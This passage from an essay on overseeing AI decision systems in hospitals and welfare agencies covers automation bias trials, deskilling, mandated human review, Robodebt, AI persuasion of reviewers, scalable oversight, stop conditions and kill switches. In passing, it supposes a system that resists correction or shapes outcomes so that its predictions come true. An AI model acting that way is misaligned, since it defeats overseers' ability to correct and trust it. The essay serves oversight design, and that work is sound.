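| 10 minutes | 8 | 2 | 167 hours | 21 |
| 10 minutes for the riskiest 100, 30 seconds for the rest | 6 | 4 | 24 hours | 3 |

Going from one reviewer to 21 prevents four more errors a day. That is easy to justify if the errors are fatal doses, but not if they are unnecessary blood tests. The mixed plan is much cheaper, but someone other than the system should decide which cases are risky.

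Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If the fast reviewer wrongly overrules 1% of the 990 correct decisions, he or she adds about ten errors a day and removes only four, so the hospital would make fewer errors without a reviewer. The hospital has to measure both the errors reviewers miss and the correct decisions they overturn.

These catch rates describe ordinary slips. A specification error can be much harder to detect by reviewing one case at a time. If an intensive care system turns away the sickest patients, each refusal may look like a reasonable judgement about a scarce bed, and the pattern appears only in the totals.

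### Doctors who followed bad advice

The 40% figure is invented, but experiments have measured how strongly wrong advice affects people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

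| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The product was not real, so the study measured how people respond to advice they think comes from AI. The advice was also wrong so often that few hospitals would buy such a tool.

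*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, which should have made them harder to mislead. In mid-2025 they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

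The doctors with the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the altered advice had no effect on the three cases where it was sound, it lowered scores on the cases where it was flawed by about 28 points. The trial was small and involved no real patients. The advice was also wrong far more often than a good system's would be. The result could therefore be too pessimistic, or it could be too optimistic because people may check less carefully after 200 correct answers in a row.

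Tao and colleagues looked for signs that physicians in real consultations were copying their chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely do better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had received the assessments from the notes of those who hadn't. This is good evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote, but it doesn't show how often they would have caught a bad assessment.

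Doctors can also trust a system too little, as Penda's clinical officers did when they followed good advice only in part. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial with 50 physicians, in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Developers have since replaced that model, but the result shows that a human in charge can lose most of a system's benefit while still letting some of its errors through.

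Asking the system to explain itself is not a reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Both findings are discouraging for human review of a superintelligence, whose answers would be the hardest to check.

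### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Competent reviewers may lose their skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, only in examinations done without the software.

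In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Loss of skill, or deskilling, is one explanation, but the study was observational and other things changed too. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with the software, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more people from the waiting list. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study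 did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which could strongly affect how much they find.

Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than before they started using it. Either a change in the patients or worse habits among the doctors could explain the drop. Later evidence is mixed. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a prospective trial that found no change in skill.

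Hospitals often plan to protect skills by having staff sometimes work without the system. The Polish doctors did this on days when the software was off. If their skills did decline, regular unaided practice was not enough to prevent it. A hospital therefore has to measure how well its staff perform unaided, as well as scheduling unaided sessions.

### Rules that require a human

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring an official to oversee it. Ben Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. The first is that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. Discussing software that bans email accounts, he gave one reason for this, which is that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm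 oversight*, 2025).

The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that requiring human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision.

If an official had checked the program's figures before approving each of the 20,000 notices Robodebt sent every week, nearly all would have passed, because the arithmetic was correct. The debts would still have been unlawful, and the government could have told critics that a human had reviewed every notice.

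Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public would then have to review and approve that justification democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can test its reviewers before it relies on them. But the public can judge only what the agency discloses, and the Robodebt proposal that went to Cabinet left out income averaging. Even if most oversight rules fail, removing the reviewers would not make a bad algorithm safer, so Green's argument supports demanding better evidence rather than letting systems decide alone.

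### A system that argues its case

A system that can hold a conversation may talk a reviewer out of a sound objection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The preprint comes from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had prepared for hours. The debaters then spent about eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.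 In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity, and AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of its writing. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

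The participants were paid volunteers discussing politics with a stranger, so a radiologist discussing an X-ray might be harder to persuade. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but the fading would not help a reviewer whose approval takes effect the same day.

The results suggest that an institution can take two simple precautions. It can limit how much a system writes in support of a decision, and it can have the reviewer read the patient's file before the system's argument. This would reduce the advantage the system gains by writing more, but the AI with limited output was still as persuasive as a coached debater, and a superintelligence might need only a few sentences to persuade a reviewer.

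### When the system disagrees with every expert

The most important cases would be those in which a superintelligence disagrees with every expert. Ueda and colleagues point out that it could fail to persuade anyone even when it is right, because its reasoning is too complex. It could also persuade everyone when it is wrong. So how convincing people find its argument is weak evidence of whether it is correct.

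If a system disagrees with all of a hospital's experts in 100 cases a year and is right in 60 of them, the experts cannot tell which 60, because they have already used everything they know to reach their own view. They can only accept all 100 recommendations or refuse them all.

If accepting a correct recommendation gains *G* and accepting a wrong one loses *L*, then accepting is worthwhile only if the probability *q* that the system is right satisfies

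*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If a wrong decision does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the hospital should follow the system's recommendation only when *q* exceeds 75%. At 60%, it should refuse, even though the system is right more often than the experts. In practice, nobody knows *q* until the hospital has followed some of the recommendations and seen the results.

If a proposed treatment is reversible and its effects appear quickly, reviewers can try it on a few consenting patients in a proper trial. They should refuse irreversible treatments. Some patients will miss a treatment that would have saved them, and the hospital should admit this openly.

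### Checking a system that knows more than its reviewers

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Ueda and colleagues suggest breaking complex reasoning into parts that humans can evaluate. For a new drug combination, a pharmacologist could check the claimed interaction, a laboratory could test it on cells, and a nurse could confirm the patient's weight.

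Checking a decision part by part works well if the decision really consists of parts that can be checked separately. But the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 82%. An omitted consideration is worse, because there is no step to check. Robodebt's arithmetic, for instance, would have passed a check at every stage. A second team should therefore list what the decision ought to take into account before seeing the system's own list.

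Another proposal is to use other AI systems as checkers. Ueda and colleagues imagine committees of less capable assistants that each examine one aspect of a decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides some early evidence for this approach. In this trial, 72 physicians worked on six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

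The researchers had planted those errors, and models may notice a planted error more easily than one they would all make themselves. This is a serious limit, given the earlier evidence that language models tend to choose the same wrong answers. If three checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% of errors get past all three. If they all miss the same 10% of errors and miss others independently, each can still miss 20% overall, but about 10% get past all three. Adding a fourth checker that misses the same 10% would hardly help. The institution should use checkers from different developers and test them on real past mistakes.

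An institution can also require predictions that it can score. Before a treatment starts, the system states the probability of a result that someone else will measure, such as a 90% chance that the patient can walk unaided in 30 days. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average of

(*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A system that says 90% a hundred times and is right 90 times scores 0.09. If it is right only 70 times, it scores 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

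Scored predictions are especially useful when the system and the experts disagree, because both can record their predictions in advance. But a system that controls the treatment can help its own predictions come true. An intensive care system could forecast every death correctly and still turn away the wrong patients. Scoring predictions is also slow for policies whose results take a decade to appear.

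If the system and the doctors disagree about whether two more months of life are worth the side effects, the patient should decide. If they disagree about whether a drug works, deferring to her does not help, because she is even less able to judge than they are. She may also be easier to persuade, so someone other than the system should explain the options to her. In public policy, one claimant's consent is not enough to decide a rule that applies to everyone.

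### A procedure for daily operation

The approver should set up the following arrangements before the system makes its first decision.

Staff need a measure of results that the system can improve only by doing its job well. A hospital could use the national death register and have its own nurses phone a random sample of patients, including people the system turned away. A ministry that wants fewer evictions could count them from court records instead of the system's reports.

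The hospital can turn this measure into a stop condition. In a hypothetical example, nurses call 200 patients a week, and about four of them, or 2%, normally report a serious complication. The hospital decides in advance to stop the system if ten or more patients report one in any week. Chance alone would trigger this rule only once every two or three years. If the true rate rose to 6%, the rule would have about a 75% chance of stopping the system in the first week and about a 94% chance within two weeks. If the rate rose only to 3%, the rule would take about three months on average to stop the system, so the hospital also needs a rule for quarterly totals.

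Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Patients, pharmacists and junior staff should be able to file them, and the reports should go to someone who does not work for the supplier. A month without reports may mean that nothing went wrong or that people have given up reporting. A hospital can test how alert its reviewers are by adding cases with known errors to their queue and blocking those cases before they affect anyone. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

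An appeal can expose a faulty rule as well as help the person who made it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, appeals helped only the people who made them. When several appeals succeed on the same ground, staff should treat this as evidence of a fault in the system and look for everyone else affected. They should also recheck a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, because the people worst affected may be too ill or frightened to complain.

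A separate program should write the system's logs, so that the system cannot edit them. Auditors from outside the institution should compare the logs with what happened to a sample of people.

Fixed responses make it harder for anyone to explain a warning away. For the invented hospital, they might look like this.

| What staff find | What happens |
|---|---|
| A death or permanent injury that reviewers link to the system | That type of decision stops the same day |
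| Ten serious complications in a weekly sample of 200 | The system stops, and staff take over its cases |
| Three successful appeals on the same ground | The rule stops applying to everyone while staff investigate |
| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors | The system handles fewer cases until they improve |
| Missing or altered logs | The whole system stops |

Ueda and colleagues recommend hospital committees with the authority to pause an AI system, but a committee that meets once a month cannot stop a system within an hour. One named person on each shift should be able to stop it without asking permission, and the committee should decide whether to restart it. That person's pay and promotion should not depend on how much the hospital uses the system. The switch must also work even if the system resists correction.

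### Keeping the ability to switch it off

Stopping a system is of little use if nobody can take over. Suppose a hospital's system makes 400 decisions a day, 100 of them urgent, and a clinician can make 20 a day unaided. Eight clinicians could make the urgent decisions and 60 of the others. The backlog would then grow by 240 a day, so the hospital could manage without the system for a day but not for a month.

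If 5% of the clinicians who can work unaided leave each year and nobody trains replacements, about 40% will be gone after ten years. Clinicians who join in the meantime may never have learned to work unaided.

| What to keep | Hospital | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Enough clinicians on every shift for the urgent cases | Officials who can decide claims by hand, starting with people who have no other income |
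| Skills | Unaided sessions with measured results | Trainees who decide cases before they see the system's answer |
| Records | Notes and reasons for each current treatment, in a form people can read | Case files and a plain statement of the rules, stored outside the supplier's control |
| Safe default | A written plan for every treatment in progress | Continued payment of last month's benefit, and a halt to debt collection |
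| Contract | The right to stop without a penalty | The same, plus the return of all data |

A system needs a safe default to fall back on when it is stopped, because stopping it can itself hurt people. Switching off an insulin controller at midnight could be more dangerous than leaving a slightly faulty one on until a nurse arrives. For welfare benefits, it is usually safer to keep paying while the software is investigated. A few people will receive too much, but nobody will lose their home because payments stopped.

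The only convincing test of these arrangements is to switch the system off for a day and see what happens. If the system prevents two injuries a day, four such rehearsals a year could lead to up to eight more injuries, so the hospital should start with the least dangerous cases and keep extra staff on call. If the staff cannot cope with a planned rehearsal, the hospital should reduce the system's caseload until they can.
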